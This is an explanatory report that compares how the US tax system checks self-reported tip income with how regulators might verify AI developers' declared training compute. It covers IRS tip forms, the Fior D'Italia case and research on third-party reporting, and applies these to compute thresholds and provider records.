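# Checking Declared AI Training Compute the Way Tax Authorities Check Tips

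## What do reported tips and declared training compute have in common?

Income tax depends heavily on figures that taxpayers report about themselves. Tips are a long-standing example, since the worker who receives them is often the only person who knows the total. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now also rely on developers to report their training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model, and legal duties can depend on the reported figure.

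A waiter in the United States might receive $900 in tips in August, $600 through card payments and $300 in notes and coins. The waiter must give the employer a signed statement of the month's total by 10 September, under the rules in *Tip recordkeeping and reporting* from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The waiter must also report the tips on a tax return. Only the $600 leaves a record, in the restaurant's payment system. US tax law calls both kinds "cash tips", but here a "card tip" is one paid electronically and a "cash tip" is one paid in notes or coins.

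In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar statement about the company's Claude AI models. He said that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Any such statement to a regulator or the public is a compute declaration. This one is loose because it gives only an upper limit, and only for most of the models. Anthropic has the exact figures, but outside readers have very little to check the limit against.

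### What the number counts

Training makes a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both can run on the same chips in the same data centre, so a bill for chips does not by itself show which the customer was doing. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds non-AI computing as a third category and argues that inspectors could hardly verify an agreement on large training runs without an agreed way of telling the three apart.

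Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating point, the format computers use to store numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Meta published enough detail about its model Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to work out the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts it at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by a simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed calculation.

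A chip that performed a million billion operations every second would need more than 300 years to complete 10^25 operations, but ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days at full speed. Real chips run well below their peak, and developers now go far beyond 10^25, so the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Outside checking looks possible because a run that large is hard to do without someone selling the chips, housing them and supplying the electricity.

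A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that lawmakers want to single out the models most likely to be dangerous. Training compute helps them do this because it tends to rise with what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones in capability, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties.

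Training compute is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models. An official who verified a declaration of training compute exactly would still have to find out how dangerous the model was.

### Why the number might come out low

In both cases, the person who knows the figure may gain by understating it. A waiter who leaves out the $300 pays less tax, and a developer who underreports compute may escape the duties that come with crossing the threshold, a motive that Erben and colleagues name. They also call verifying such figures a theoretical problem, which is fair given how little outsiders know about whether developers misreport.

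Waiters and developers have different incentives to underreport. A waiter saves a little tax on every dollar of tips he hides, so the motive exists at any income on which tax is due. A developer gains only by declaring a total below a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have needed a declaration almost three quarters too low to fall below the EU threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 would need one about a tenth too low. Lowering a declared figure from 3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 would achieve nothing under the EU rule. If developers do cheat, one would expect to find it among models whose true totals are fairly close to a threshold.

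The incentive to underreport is sometimes weak or absent. For the tax years 2025 to 2028, the IRS lets many workers deduct up to $25,000 of properly reported tips. This reduces what a waiter saves by hiding a tip, although Social Security and Medicare taxes generally remain due. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, and according to McCandlish it expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation. A developer that lobbies for this has no obvious reason to declare a falsely low figure.

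Most developers don't publish their training compute, which McCandlish attributes to competition. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that companies had not directly reported training compute for any of the leading models on her timeline. Almost all of those from the past year lacked even a crude outside estimate. She notes that researchers' estimates, where they exist, can be wrong by up to a factor of 30. With an error that large, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 could mean a true figure below 2 × 10^24 or above 10^27. Researchers could not use it to tell which side of the EU threshold a model falls on, let alone to detect a developer who had under-reported the total by a tenth.

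### Understating and not declaring

A waiter can underreport tips by writing $600 on the August statement after receiving more, or can leave out some work entirely, such as private parties paid in cash. Erben and colleagues make the same distinction for AI developers, who might report too little compute for a model or fail to report a large training run at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) frames this as a requirement that declarations be both correct and complete.

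Officials need different methods to find understated declarations and undeclared training runs. An understated declaration includes a name, a period and a number, so an official can look for a record that doesn't match it. When a run is undeclared, the official has no declaration to check and must first discover that somebody had the means to carry it out. For this, Erben and colleagues suggest methods such as identifying customers who rent very large amounts of computing and keeping a map of the big clusters of chips and their owners.

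Because both systems have reporting thresholds, an understatement can result in no report at all. A waiter who receives less than $20 in tips from one employer in a month need not report them to that employer, though they still belong on the tax return. Similarly, a developer whose model stays under 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission on grounds of compute. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold but who calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, deliberately or by accident, will therefore send no notification. The understatement should still leave a record, because the AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, even below the threshold, and lets officials ask for the documents.

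Showing that nothing is missing from a declaration is much harder than showing that a declared number is right. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one method, compute accounting. A developer would let a verifier confirm every job in its data centres, show that none of them contributed to a training run above the threshold, and show that the operations in those jobs add up to everything the data centres could have done. Any capacity left over could hide an undeclared run. The method also requires a full list of the data centres. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that outside auditors should verify how companies divide up their computing, and that the audit should cover all of it because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on computers that nobody was effectively monitoring.

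### Records, duties and penalties

Tax authorities deal with self-reported income by collecting records from other people, requiring taxpayers to keep their own, and penalising those they catch misreporting. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed, and in some places enacted, similar measures for training compute.

A third-party report is information that someone other than the declarant sends to an authority. Payment companies, for example, report card transactions to the IRS. Matching means comparing a declaration with such reports to find discrepancies. For compute, the obvious third party is the compute provider, the company that rents out or runs the data centre. Providers already record what their customers use so that they can bill for it. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that providers should also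 identify their large customers, keep records on them and report those who fit a high-risk profile to the US government. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main weakness of provider records is that each provider records only its own machines, so nobody adds up a customer's use across several providers, and chips on a developer's own premises do not appear.

Telemetry consists of measurements of hardware while it runs, such as power draw, memory use or network traffic. It reveals more than a bill does, and is meant to help distinguish training from inference and other work. Restaurants have no exact equivalent, though a counter fitted to the tip jar would come closest.

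Duties and penalties carry over more directly. A waiter must keep a daily record of tips, and a developer must draw up technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy consumption. Waiters who fail to comply can face tax penalties and developers can face fines, but these won't deter anyone who is confident that a false report can't be detected. Detection is much less developed for AI. Erben and colleagues report that the legal authority to obtain cloud providers' data remains unclear under the AI Act, so an official may have the power to fine a developer but no third-party report to check its declaration against.

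Writers on AI have borrowed from other kinds of inspection. Erben and colleagues liken customer checks by cloud companies to the EU's rules against money laundering. The closest published comparison with tax is in *Position*, where Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Compute providers would audit the number of tokens that an AI company billed, and tax authorities could check the company's own count against the providers' data. Their scheme covers inference, where each sale has a paying customer with a bill, but a training run has no customer. No published work appears to compare training compute with tips, so the comparison is this report's own and needs to be justified case by case.

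### Three questions for any record

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Much of what looks like evidence does not meet that definition. To sort out what does, it helps to ask what a source observes, who controls it, and whether it could contradict a false declaration.

The employer's annual wage statement, Form W-2, shows why all three are necessary. An outsider completes the form and the government receives it, but the tip total isn't independent, because it is the amount the waiter reported to the employer. If the waiter left out the $300, the form omits it too, and matching the form against the tax return won't reveal the gap. A record of card payments is independent of the waiter's report because it starts with the customer's payment. It could expose a waiter who reported $400 when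 the card tips alone came to $600, but it can't reveal the $300 in cash.

Developers' own logs cover the training run in more detail than any outsider's record, but the developer decides what goes into them. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate training compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's design, so that officials can check whether the results agree. They concede that this would not detect fraud, since both results rest on information from the developer. The developer has less control over a provider's records, unless the two are closely tied or are the same company.

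Suppose an independent provider's bills show that a developer rented enough chip time for at most 5 × 10^25 operations, and the developer declares a model at 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. The declaration could still be true, because the developer may have spent the rest of the chip time on inference or experiments. Erben and colleagues accept that such billing data gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run. If the bills had shown enough chip time for at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations, they would have ruled out a run above the threshold, provided the developer had no other chips. To show that a declared figure is too low, an official needs evidence that the training run used more than that amount, which requires knowing what the chips were doing as well as how long the developer had them.

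## How does the US tax system check tips?

A couple pays for a $100 dinner by card and adds an $18 tip. The next evening, another couple orders the same food from the same waiter, pays in cash and leaves a $12 tip. The waiter owes tax on all $30. The $18 is recorded on the card slip, in the restaurant's sales system and in the card processor's files, but the $12 goes unrecorded unless the waiter writes it down.

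### From the table to the tax return

The IRS's *Publication 531*, a guide for employees who receive tips, gives the rules for the waiter's daily record. Each entry lists the day's cash tips, the card tips that the employer has passed on, and any share that the waiter gave to colleagues, with their names. The waiter can keep a diary or a collection of bills and card slips. The waiter doesn't submit these records, but keeps them in case the IRS questions a tax return. The diary is therefore probably the only place where the $12 would be recorded as a cash tip, and only if the waiter is diligent.

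The monthly statement to the employer is less detailed. The IRS requires only a single total that doesn't separate cards from cash, so a statement that leaves out the $12 looks the same as one from a waiter who never received it. The total also excludes whatever the waiter passed on to colleagues. If $3 of the $18 went to the colleague who cleared the table, the waiter reports $15 and the colleague reports $3. An honest report can therefore be lower than the tips on the waiter's card slips. These transfers cancel out across the whole staff, so a restaurant's total is easier to check than an individual's.

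The employer uses the statement to work out payroll taxes. It withholds income tax and the waiter's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, and it also pays the employer's share. The waiter often has the tips already, so the employer takes the tax on them out of the hourly wage. If the wage is too small, the waiter can pay the employer the difference.

After the end of the year, the employer adds up the statements and enters the total on Form W-2, so anything missing from the statements is also missing from the form. The form can also differ from the diary for an innocent reason, because tips that a waiter receives in December and reports in early January belong on the following year's form. The waiter then copies the W-2 figure onto the tax return, adds any tips not reported to the employer, and uses a separate form to calculate the Social Security and Medicare taxes on them. This is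 the last chance to include a forgotten $12, and it again depends on the waiter.

Form 1099-K is the only document in the chain that neither the waiter nor the restaurant prepares. The payment company sends it to the IRS and the restaurant, and it shows the restaurant's gross card receipts for the year. "Gross" means the company subtracts nothing for fees or refunds. According to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025), card payments of any amount must be reported, while payment apps need to report only businesses that receive more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions. The total includes the couple's $118, food and tip together, along with every other card payment the restaurant took that year.

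An official can use the form to check whether a restaurant declared its card sales. The form doesn't show what one waiter earned, since it has no entry for individual staff, and it doesn't include the $12. The IRS instructions dated December 2026 do add a box for tips, because a 2025 law requires payers to report them. That box probably matters most to self-employed people, such as drivers whose passengers tip through an app, since an employed waiter's tips go on Form W-2.

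### Form 8027 and the 8 percent rule

Larger restaurants must also file Form 8027, an annual return that lists both card tips and reported tips. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 8027* (2025) requires it where customers eat on the premises and customarily tip, and where the employer normally had more than ten employees on a typical business day. An owner of several restaurants counts the staff of all of them together but files a separate form for each.

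On the form, the employer enters the year's card tips, the sales on the card slips that included those tips, the total tips that staff reported from all sources, and total food and drink sales. An official can see at once from these figures whether staff reported less in total tips than they received by card. The form has no figure for the cash tips that customers actually left, because the employer doesn't have one.

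Form 8027 also automatically triggers a calculation. If staff report tips of less than 8 percent of sales, the employer must allocate the difference to the workers whose reports were low. In the IRS's example, a restaurant has sales of $100,000 in one pay period and its staff report $6,200 in tips. Eight percent of sales is $8,000, so the employer must allocate $1,800. One waiter, who served $23,000 of the sales, reported $1,810. This is more than that waiter's share of the 8 percent, so the waiter receives no allocation. Another, who served $12,000, reported $450 against a share of $900 and is allocated $430.

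The employer puts the $430 in its own box on the colleague's W-2 and withholds no tax on it. The colleague generally has to declare it as income, unless adequate records, such as a good diary, show that the true tips were lower. A restaurant where people tip badly can ask the IRS for a lower rate, down to 2 percent, and has to support the request with details such as its opening hours, average bill, type of clientele and a copy of the menu.

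Eight percent is far below what most card customers tip. The IRS warns that the rate is for allocation only and that staff must report everything they receive. Even so, staff who receive 15 percent and report 9 percent trigger no allocation. The employer must still file the form, as the IRS confirms in a separate answer to employers.

### A restaurant that passes

Suppose a restaurant sells $1,000,000 of food and drink in a year. Customers who pay by card spend $700,000 of that and tip 18 percent, or $126,000. The rest pay in cash and tip 12 percent of the remaining $300,000, or $36,000. The staff receive $162,000 in tips and report $130,000, so $32,000 goes unreported.

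| Check | Figures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent rule | $80,000 needed, $130,000 reported | No allocation |
| Card tips against reported tips | $126,000 on slips, $130,000 reported | No discrepancy |
| Form 1099-K against the restaurant's card receipts | $826,000 in both, ignoring sales tax | No discrepancy |
| Tip rate on cash sales against the rate on cards | 1.3 percent against 18 percent | Suspicious |

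The 1.3 percent assumes that staff reported every card tip, which leaves $4,000 of reported cash tips on $300,000 of cash sales. The IRS recommends this comparison to employers as a quick way to check whether staff are reporting all their tips, and a gap this wide would be hard to explain if they were. The comparison doesn't show how much is missing, though. Cash customers in this restaurant tip a third less than card customers, but nobody recorded that, so an official has to assume a cash tip rate to estimate the shortfall.

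### Estimating the cash tips: Fior D'Italia

The IRS made such an assumption about Fior D'Italia, a restaurant in San Francisco, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The restaurant's staff reported $247,181 in tips for 1991, but tips on card slips alone came to $364,786. For 1992 they reported $220,845, against $338,161 on the slips. *U.S. Supreme Court Reviews Employers' Responsibilities Regarding Tip Reporting and FICA Taxes* (Wilson and Enghagen, 2004) traces the audit to these inconsistencies on the restaurant's Forms 8027. The 8 percent rule would not have caught the inconsistencies, because the figures in the case imply sales of roughly $2.8 million in 1991, and the staff had reported almost 9 percent of that in tips.

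The IRS estimated the missing tips for the restaurant as a whole, without working out how much each waiter had received. It calculated from the card slips that customers had tipped an average of 14.49 percent in 1991. It assumed that cash customers had tipped at the same rate and multiplied that rate by the restaurant's total receipts to get $403,726 in tips. Subtracting the reported tips left $156,545. The IRS applied the employer's 7.65 percent share of Social Security and Medicare taxes to that amount and billed the restaurant for $11,976. The same steps for 1992, with a rate of 14.29 percent, gave $147,529 in unreported tips and a bill for $11,286.

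The restaurant argued that the IRS had to establish each employee's tips before it could add them up and tax the employer. Two lower courts agreed. In *United States v. Fior D'Italia, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three and held that the IRS may estimate the total directly, as long as its method is reasonable. The restaurant had agreed not to dispute the figures, so the Court approved the method without deciding whether the estimates were right.

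The majority accepted that the method can overstate what an employer owes. Cash customers tend to tip at a lower rate, and the total can include tips on which no Social Security tax is due, such as those of a worker who receives less than $20 in tips in a month. The restaurant added that some customers write a large tip on the slip and take part of it back in cash. An employer can contest an estimate with evidence on all of these points. The Journal of Accountancy's *Unreported Tips and FICA* (2002) advised restaurants to start documenting such evidence, though it said the paperwork might be substantial.

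In this case, only $38,940 of the shortfall that the IRS estimated for 1991 depended on the assumption about cash customers. The other $117,605, about three quarters of the total, was the amount by which tips on card slips exceeded the tips the staff reported. That part would stand even if every cash customer had left nothing.

In the million-dollar restaurant, by contrast, the whole finding depends on it. Eighteen percent of $1,000,000 is $180,000, and subtracting the $130,000 that staff reported leaves $50,000. An official using this estimate would correctly conclude that staff had under-reported, but the true amount is $32,000, so the estimate is too high by more than half. An optional worksheet for employers in the Form 8027 instructions gives the same $50,000, labeled "potential unreported tips". In a real restaurant, the worksheet could overestimate by even more, because it calculates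 the card tip rate only from slips that include a tip.

Three justices objected to holding the restaurant liable for this. HR Daily Advisor's *Employment Taxes*, a summary for personnel managers, gives their reasons. Owners are pursued for their workers' under-reporting, and an owner who wants to contest the bill needs detailed records of each employee's tips, which the law doesn't require owners to keep. The dissenters called this "a burden unintended by Congress". Wilson and Enghagen also cite the dissent's point that the law bars employers from doing much more than collecting the reports, filing them and paying the tax. A restaurant that suspected its waiters' statements were false would therefore have little power to correct them.

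The majority replied that the employer owes no interest or penalty unless the IRS demands the money and the employer fails to pay on time. That is a fair answer to the complaint that owners are being punished for other people's reports. The majority also refused to accept that restaurants can't produce evidence of their own, in a passage the IRS quoted a few months later in a letter defending the method. This reply is weaker. An owner can look up card fees and wages, but only the waiters know the most important fact, how much cash customers tipped, and they have a reason not to volunteer it.

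### Why a service charge is not a tip

Estimates from card slips work only if the slips separate tips from other charges. Suppose the couple with the $100 dinner had come in a party of eight, and the restaurant adds 18 percent to the bill of every large party. The IRS does not treat that charge as a tip, even if it appears on the tip line and goes to the same waiter, because customers must be free to decide whether to tip and how much. The charge is part of the price of the meal and belongs to the restaurant. The restaurant may keep it, and any part it pays to staff is wages.

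If the party chooses to add another 2 percent, that 2 percent is a tip. An amount written on a blank line is still a tip when suggestions of 15, 18 and 20 percent are printed beneath it, because the customer can ignore them. If a payment screen doesn't let the customer enter zero, the amount is a service charge.

Service charges are much easier to check than tips. The restaurant pays them through its payroll and has its own record of each amount, so the tax on them doesn't depend on a waiter's statement. According to the IRS, its examiners may take a sample of a day's receipts and follow a transaction from the customer's bill through the sales system to the payroll. They also ask how the restaurant keeps the charges separate from tips. If $100,000 of the million-dollar restaurant's card sales had carried an automatic 18 percent service charge, $18,000 of the supposed $126,000 in card tips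 would be wages. An official who missed this would look for tip reports on money that the staff had already received, and paid tax on, as ordinary pay.

### Agreements in place of audits

Under *Fior D'Italia*, the IRS can examine a restaurant without first examining any waiter's records. That made examinations simpler, but they are still slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Tip Income Under the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026) quotes the IRS as saying that tip income is "harder to detect during an audit" than other pay. The IRS therefore also offers employers a voluntary agreement. The employer takes on certain duties, and the IRS does not start tip audits of the employer or its staff while they meet those duties.

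Casinos can sign a Gaming Industry Tip Compliance Agreement, and other businesses can sign a Tip Rate Determination Agreement. Under both, the IRS and the employer use past records to set a minimum tip rate for each job, and at least three quarters of the tipped staff must sign an agreement to report tips at or above that rate. The employer sends the IRS a yearly list of those who haven't signed. The rate substitutes for a record that doesn't exist, so the result is accurate only if the rate is. A far more common contract, the Tip Reporting Alternative Commitment, sets no rate. The employer promises to run a sound reporting procedure and train its staff, and it doesn't have to send the IRS a yearly list.

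The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the agency was barely enforcing these agreements. TIGTA's *Billions in Tip-Related Tax Noncompliance Are Not Fully Addressed* (2018) covers 6,513 employers with agreements and estimates that 1,971 of them had unreported tips in 2016, worth nearly $1.66 billion. Employers that had promised only procedures and training accounted for 72 percent of that amount. All of them were protected from tip audits. About 65,000 of the training-based agreements were in force in 2017. In the five years to 2017, the IRS completed 53 reviews of whether employers were keeping their promises, 36 of them in the first year, and revoked 13 agreements.

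The IRS spent much of its time resetting tip rates for casinos. Workers had been moving to casinos with lower reporting rates, so the IRS made the agreements in each area expire together, and every three years the Las Vegas renewals took up most of its local agents' time. Employers without an agreement were also unlikely to be examined, so they gained very little by signing a contract that protected them from examination. TIGTA projected $6.3 billion in unreported tips at 15,771 of these employers for 2016, when the IRS completed 34 tip examinations.

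These sums are projections and may be too high. TIGTA used the IRS's own criteria for spotting suspicious employers, but the sales figures it relied on can include merchandise or hotel rooms, which people don't tip on in the same way. Ninety-five hotels and other property businesses accounted for more than $400 million of the $1.66 billion. The counts of reviews and examinations don't have this problem, and they are more damaging to the IRS. IRS managers replied that one casino agreement covers many workers at once, that agreements achieve better compliance than ordinary examinations would, and that they were short of examiners. TIGTA calculated that tip examinations had led to demands for $889 per hour of work, while an agent's salary cost an average of $67 an hour, which suggests that more examiners would have brought in more money than they cost.

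The audit covers the years up to 2017, and some things have changed since. IRS management agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, including a greater focus on high-risk employers and longer terms for casinos that comply. The IRS modified the casino programme in 2020, and in 2026 it still offers all three kinds of agreement. A larger change came with the 2025 law that created the deduction for tips, which requires employers to report each worker's total tips separately on Form W-2, along with a code for the worker's occupation, with some relief for the first year. The codes could help the IRS find restaurants whose waiters report far less than waiters elsewhere.

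## How much have electronic records improved income reporting?

Many restaurants now accept only cards, and *The Politics of Tax-Free Tips*, an essay in the magazine Compact, concludes that owners and tax authorities can track servers' income more easily than ever. It reports that Americans used cards for slightly more than half of their purchases in 2008 and nearly two thirds of their payments in 2023.

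Electronic payments can leave a complete record of tips. Balla-Elliott and Norwich linked sales and payroll records at 20,000 US firms and followed tips from the customer's payment to the worker's earnings, according to the abstract quoted by Cowen (2026) in *The economics of tips*. They found that tips were a nearly constant share of a firm's revenue, which gives some support for estimating tips from sales, as the IRS did with Fior D'Italia. But they used the firms' own records, which are far more detailed than the yearly totals the IRS mostly receives.

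Much of the best evidence on whether people report more honestly once electronic records exist comes from income other than tips.

### Income that somebody else reports

The IRS measures misreporting by auditing a partly random sample of tax returns and grouping the results by how much third parties tell it about each type of income. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) gives the misreporting rates for 2014 to 2016.

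| What the IRS receives | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld | Wages and salaries | 1 percent |
| Full reports, no tax withheld | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6 percent |
| Some reports | Partnership income, capital gains | 15 percent |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors' income, rents, royalties | 55 percent |

Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the latest rates, for 2022, are unchanged in the top and bottom rows. This is unsurprising, because the IRS projected them from audits of the same 2014 to 2016 returns. The IRS had scheduled an update for autumn 2025 but still had not published it in November 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The bottom row accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in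 income tax that individuals underreported in 2022, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

The tip figure on a waiter's Form W-2 comes from the waiter, so tips may not belong in the top row even though they reach the IRS with the rest of the waiter's pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Tip Income* quotes an IRS statement acknowledging that tips probably have a lower compliance rate than other wages. The IRS attributes this to incomplete third-party reporting as well as the use of cash.

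These correlations don't prove that reporting to the IRS causes the difference, because wage earners and sole proprietors differ in other ways. Wage earners have tax withheld by their employers and have few business expenses to get wrong, and a person who wants to hide income may choose a trade that runs on cash. The 55 percent also includes an adjustment for what auditors miss. If some auditors find that 5 percent of a type of income is missing and the most successful find 10 percent, the IRS assumes that the true rate is 10 percent. Research that McDermott cites suggests that this adjustment roughly tripled the estimates of underreported income for 2006 to 2013, mainly for income that leaves few records. Some adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts for part of the contrast between the rows.

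There is better evidence that reports change behaviour. When the United States began requiring a Social Security number for every dependant a taxpayer claimed, 7 million dependants disappeared from tax returns, most of whom had been claimed fraudulently. Nothing else about those families is likely to have changed so abruptly.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark.

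The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. People who received one declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on income with a third-party report, which suggests that taxpayers had little of that income left to hide. The random selection makes this stronger evidence than the IRS table. However, third-party reporting itself was not assigned at random, so the objections about wage earners and sole proprietors still partly apply to the difference in evasion between the two kinds of income. The audits could also have missed income that an employer and a worker had agreed to keep off the books.

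### What happened when card companies began to report

In *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*, Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) studied the introduction of a new third-party report, Form 1099-K, whereas the Danish researchers studied a reporting system already in place. Payment companies first had to file the form for payments made in 2011. Two of the five authors worked at the IRS, and the team had access to the tax returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. A sole proprietor owns a business directly, without a company or partners, and pays personal income tax on its profit.

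They began with a model of an owner who wants to keep as much money as possible. Call the true profit P, the reported receipts R and the reported expenses E. The tax rate is t, the fine on each dollar of hidden profit is f, which is larger than t, and the probability that the IRS detects the evasion is p. On average the owner keeps

P − t(R − E) − p × f × [P − (R − E)]

The form changes p, the probability of detection. K is the total that the payment company has reported. If the owner reports receipts below K, the tax return contradicts the form, and p is 1 in the model. Every hidden dollar then saves t but costs the larger amount f, so no owner in the model would report less than K. If the owner reports receipts of at least K, p is lower, and it falls further as the owner reports more receipts or claims fewer expenses.

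For example, three café owners might each take in $100,000 a year. The first takes $60,000 by card and used to report $45,000 in total. Once the form exists, that owner has to report at least $60,000, and the model predicts that the owner will report that amount or not much more. The second also takes $60,000 by card but already reported $85,000, so the form doesn't contradict the return. The third takes mostly cash, with $20,000 by card, and reports $50,000. The form doesn't contradict that return either, although the return omits half the receipts.

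The third café helps explain why the form might do little overall. Businesses that deal mainly in cash have the most opportunity to hide receipts, but the form covers the smallest share of their receipts. Slemrod and colleagues also expected that owners who had to report more receipts would claim more expenses, because no third party reports expenses.

About 1 million of the 23 million sole proprietors received at least one form for 2011. Their combined reported profit did not jump that year. To find out whether some owners had responded, the researchers divided each owner's card total by the receipts on the tax return. A ratio near one meant the owner had reported roughly what the payment company had, and about a tenth of businesses were within 5 percent of one. The researchers compared these owners with those whose card total was less than half of their reported receipts, who had little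 reason to react. They adjusted for the different rates at which the groups had been growing, and repeated the comparison for years before the form existed, when it should have shown no effect. The errors in those years were small.

Because of the form, as many as 30 percent of the owners who reported receipts near the card total filed a business tax return for the first time. Those who already filed increased their reported receipts by as much as 24 percent and their claimed expenses by as much as 13 percent. Much of the increase in expenses was listed under "Other Expenses". Owners who matched the card total were unusually likely to report expenses exactly equal to receipts, which leaves no profit to tax.

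The researchers conclude that the extra expenses largely offset the extra receipts. The two percentages don't quite show this, because a 13 percent rise in expenses can't cancel a 24 percent rise in receipts unless expenses were much larger than receipts to begin with. But both figures are the upper ends of separate estimates, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in profit. Since reported expenses also rose, reported profit rose by less than reported receipts.

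Some owners who reported close to the card total were surely honest. A business that sells only online may have no cash receipts, and the researchers found evidence of such businesses. They also found evidence of owners who took cash but probably reported only about the card total to avoid contradicting it. Even an honest online seller's receipts would rarely match the form exactly, because the form can include sales tax and purchases that customers later returned. For the same reasons, a return below the card total isn't proof of evasion. About 10 percent of businesses reported less than the form did, though only 2.5 percent were more than 5 percent below it. It is therefore a simplification to say that detection is certain. The IRS has to allow for innocent differences, and some owners may not have read the form or understood what it was for.

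Slemrod and colleagues found no evidence in the distribution of reported amounts that owners who were paid through apps kept their totals just below the form's reporting limits. They couldn't tell whether owners had offered discounts for cash, which would have reduced the card total.

The study covers only the first two years of the form and doesn't use audits, so the researchers inferred evasion from patterns in the returns. It also covers business owners, while most waiters are employees with few expenses to inflate. The form made people report up to the recorded amount but gave them no new reason to report more, and that part of the result also applies to tips.

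### When the misreporting moves

In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied companies in Ecuador that the tax authority had notified about a gap between their declared revenue and what third parties had reported. The companies filed amended returns with higher revenue, matching the third-party total when the notice gave it. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so $100,000 of newly declared revenue would add only $4,000 to taxable profit.

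The tax authority was right about the revenue but collected very little. Some of the added costs may have been real, since a company that hides sales may also hide what it spent on them. But a company with $100,000 in unreported sales would rarely also have $96,000 in unreported costs.

Training compute is similar, except that inference and experiments are subtracted instead of costs. Unless another record covers those uses, an official who knows a developer's total chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were in use) must take the developer's word for how much to subtract. If developers responded as these companies did, better records of rented chips would make the declared totals accurate, and any misreporting would shift to how the chips were used.

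Records also matter more when officials are likely to read them. In Spain, a special unit more closely monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018), which McDermott also discusses, found an excess of companies just below that line. The excess was larger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail, because an inspector would have more to check. The US form produced no such cluster at its reporting limit, possibly because crossing that limit brought only an extra document, while crossing the Spanish line brought closer attention from officials. A compute threshold resembles the Spanish line, since a developer that crosses it also takes on new duties.

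### Tips in the Census Bureau's data

The most detailed evidence on tips themselves comes from *Tip of the Iceberg* (2024), in which the US Census Bureau economists Basker, Foster and Stinson studied single-location, full-service restaurants from 2005 to 2018. They used the bureau's business registers to find the restaurants and their revenue, and W-2 forms to find the workers and their reported tips. For some workers, they could add household survey answers that gave the worker's occupation or the tips mentioned to an interviewer.

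Most workers in tipped jobs reported some tips, but less than they had received. The surveys were no more complete. Of the workers who appeared in both sources, 35 percent had tips on a W-2 and 22 percent told the interviewer about any. About half of those with tips on their W-2 mentioned none in the survey. Even in an anonymous interview, where people may have less reason to hide income than on a tax return, only 5 percent of workers mentioned tips and had none on a W-2.

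Reporting improved over the period, with fewer restaurants reporting no tips and reported tips growing as a share of revenue. The 2024 *Tip of the Iceberg* paper attributes the rise to changes in how customers pay and in the incentives to report. Card use grew throughout these years and Form 1099-K was introduced partway through, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Slemrod and colleagues found that the form had a small effect, which suggests that it didn't cause most of the improvement on its own, though they studied different taxpayers.

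Even so, the paper estimates that about $8 billion a year in tips at these restaurants never reached the tax data. In a second paper with the same main title, *Tip of the Iceberg* (2026), Basker and colleagues put the missing tips at just over $4 billion a year. Both papers cover single-location restaurants over the same fourteen years. The tips customers left can't have changed between the two papers, and the reported tips probably didn't change much, so the difference most likely comes from the economists' estimate of what customers left.

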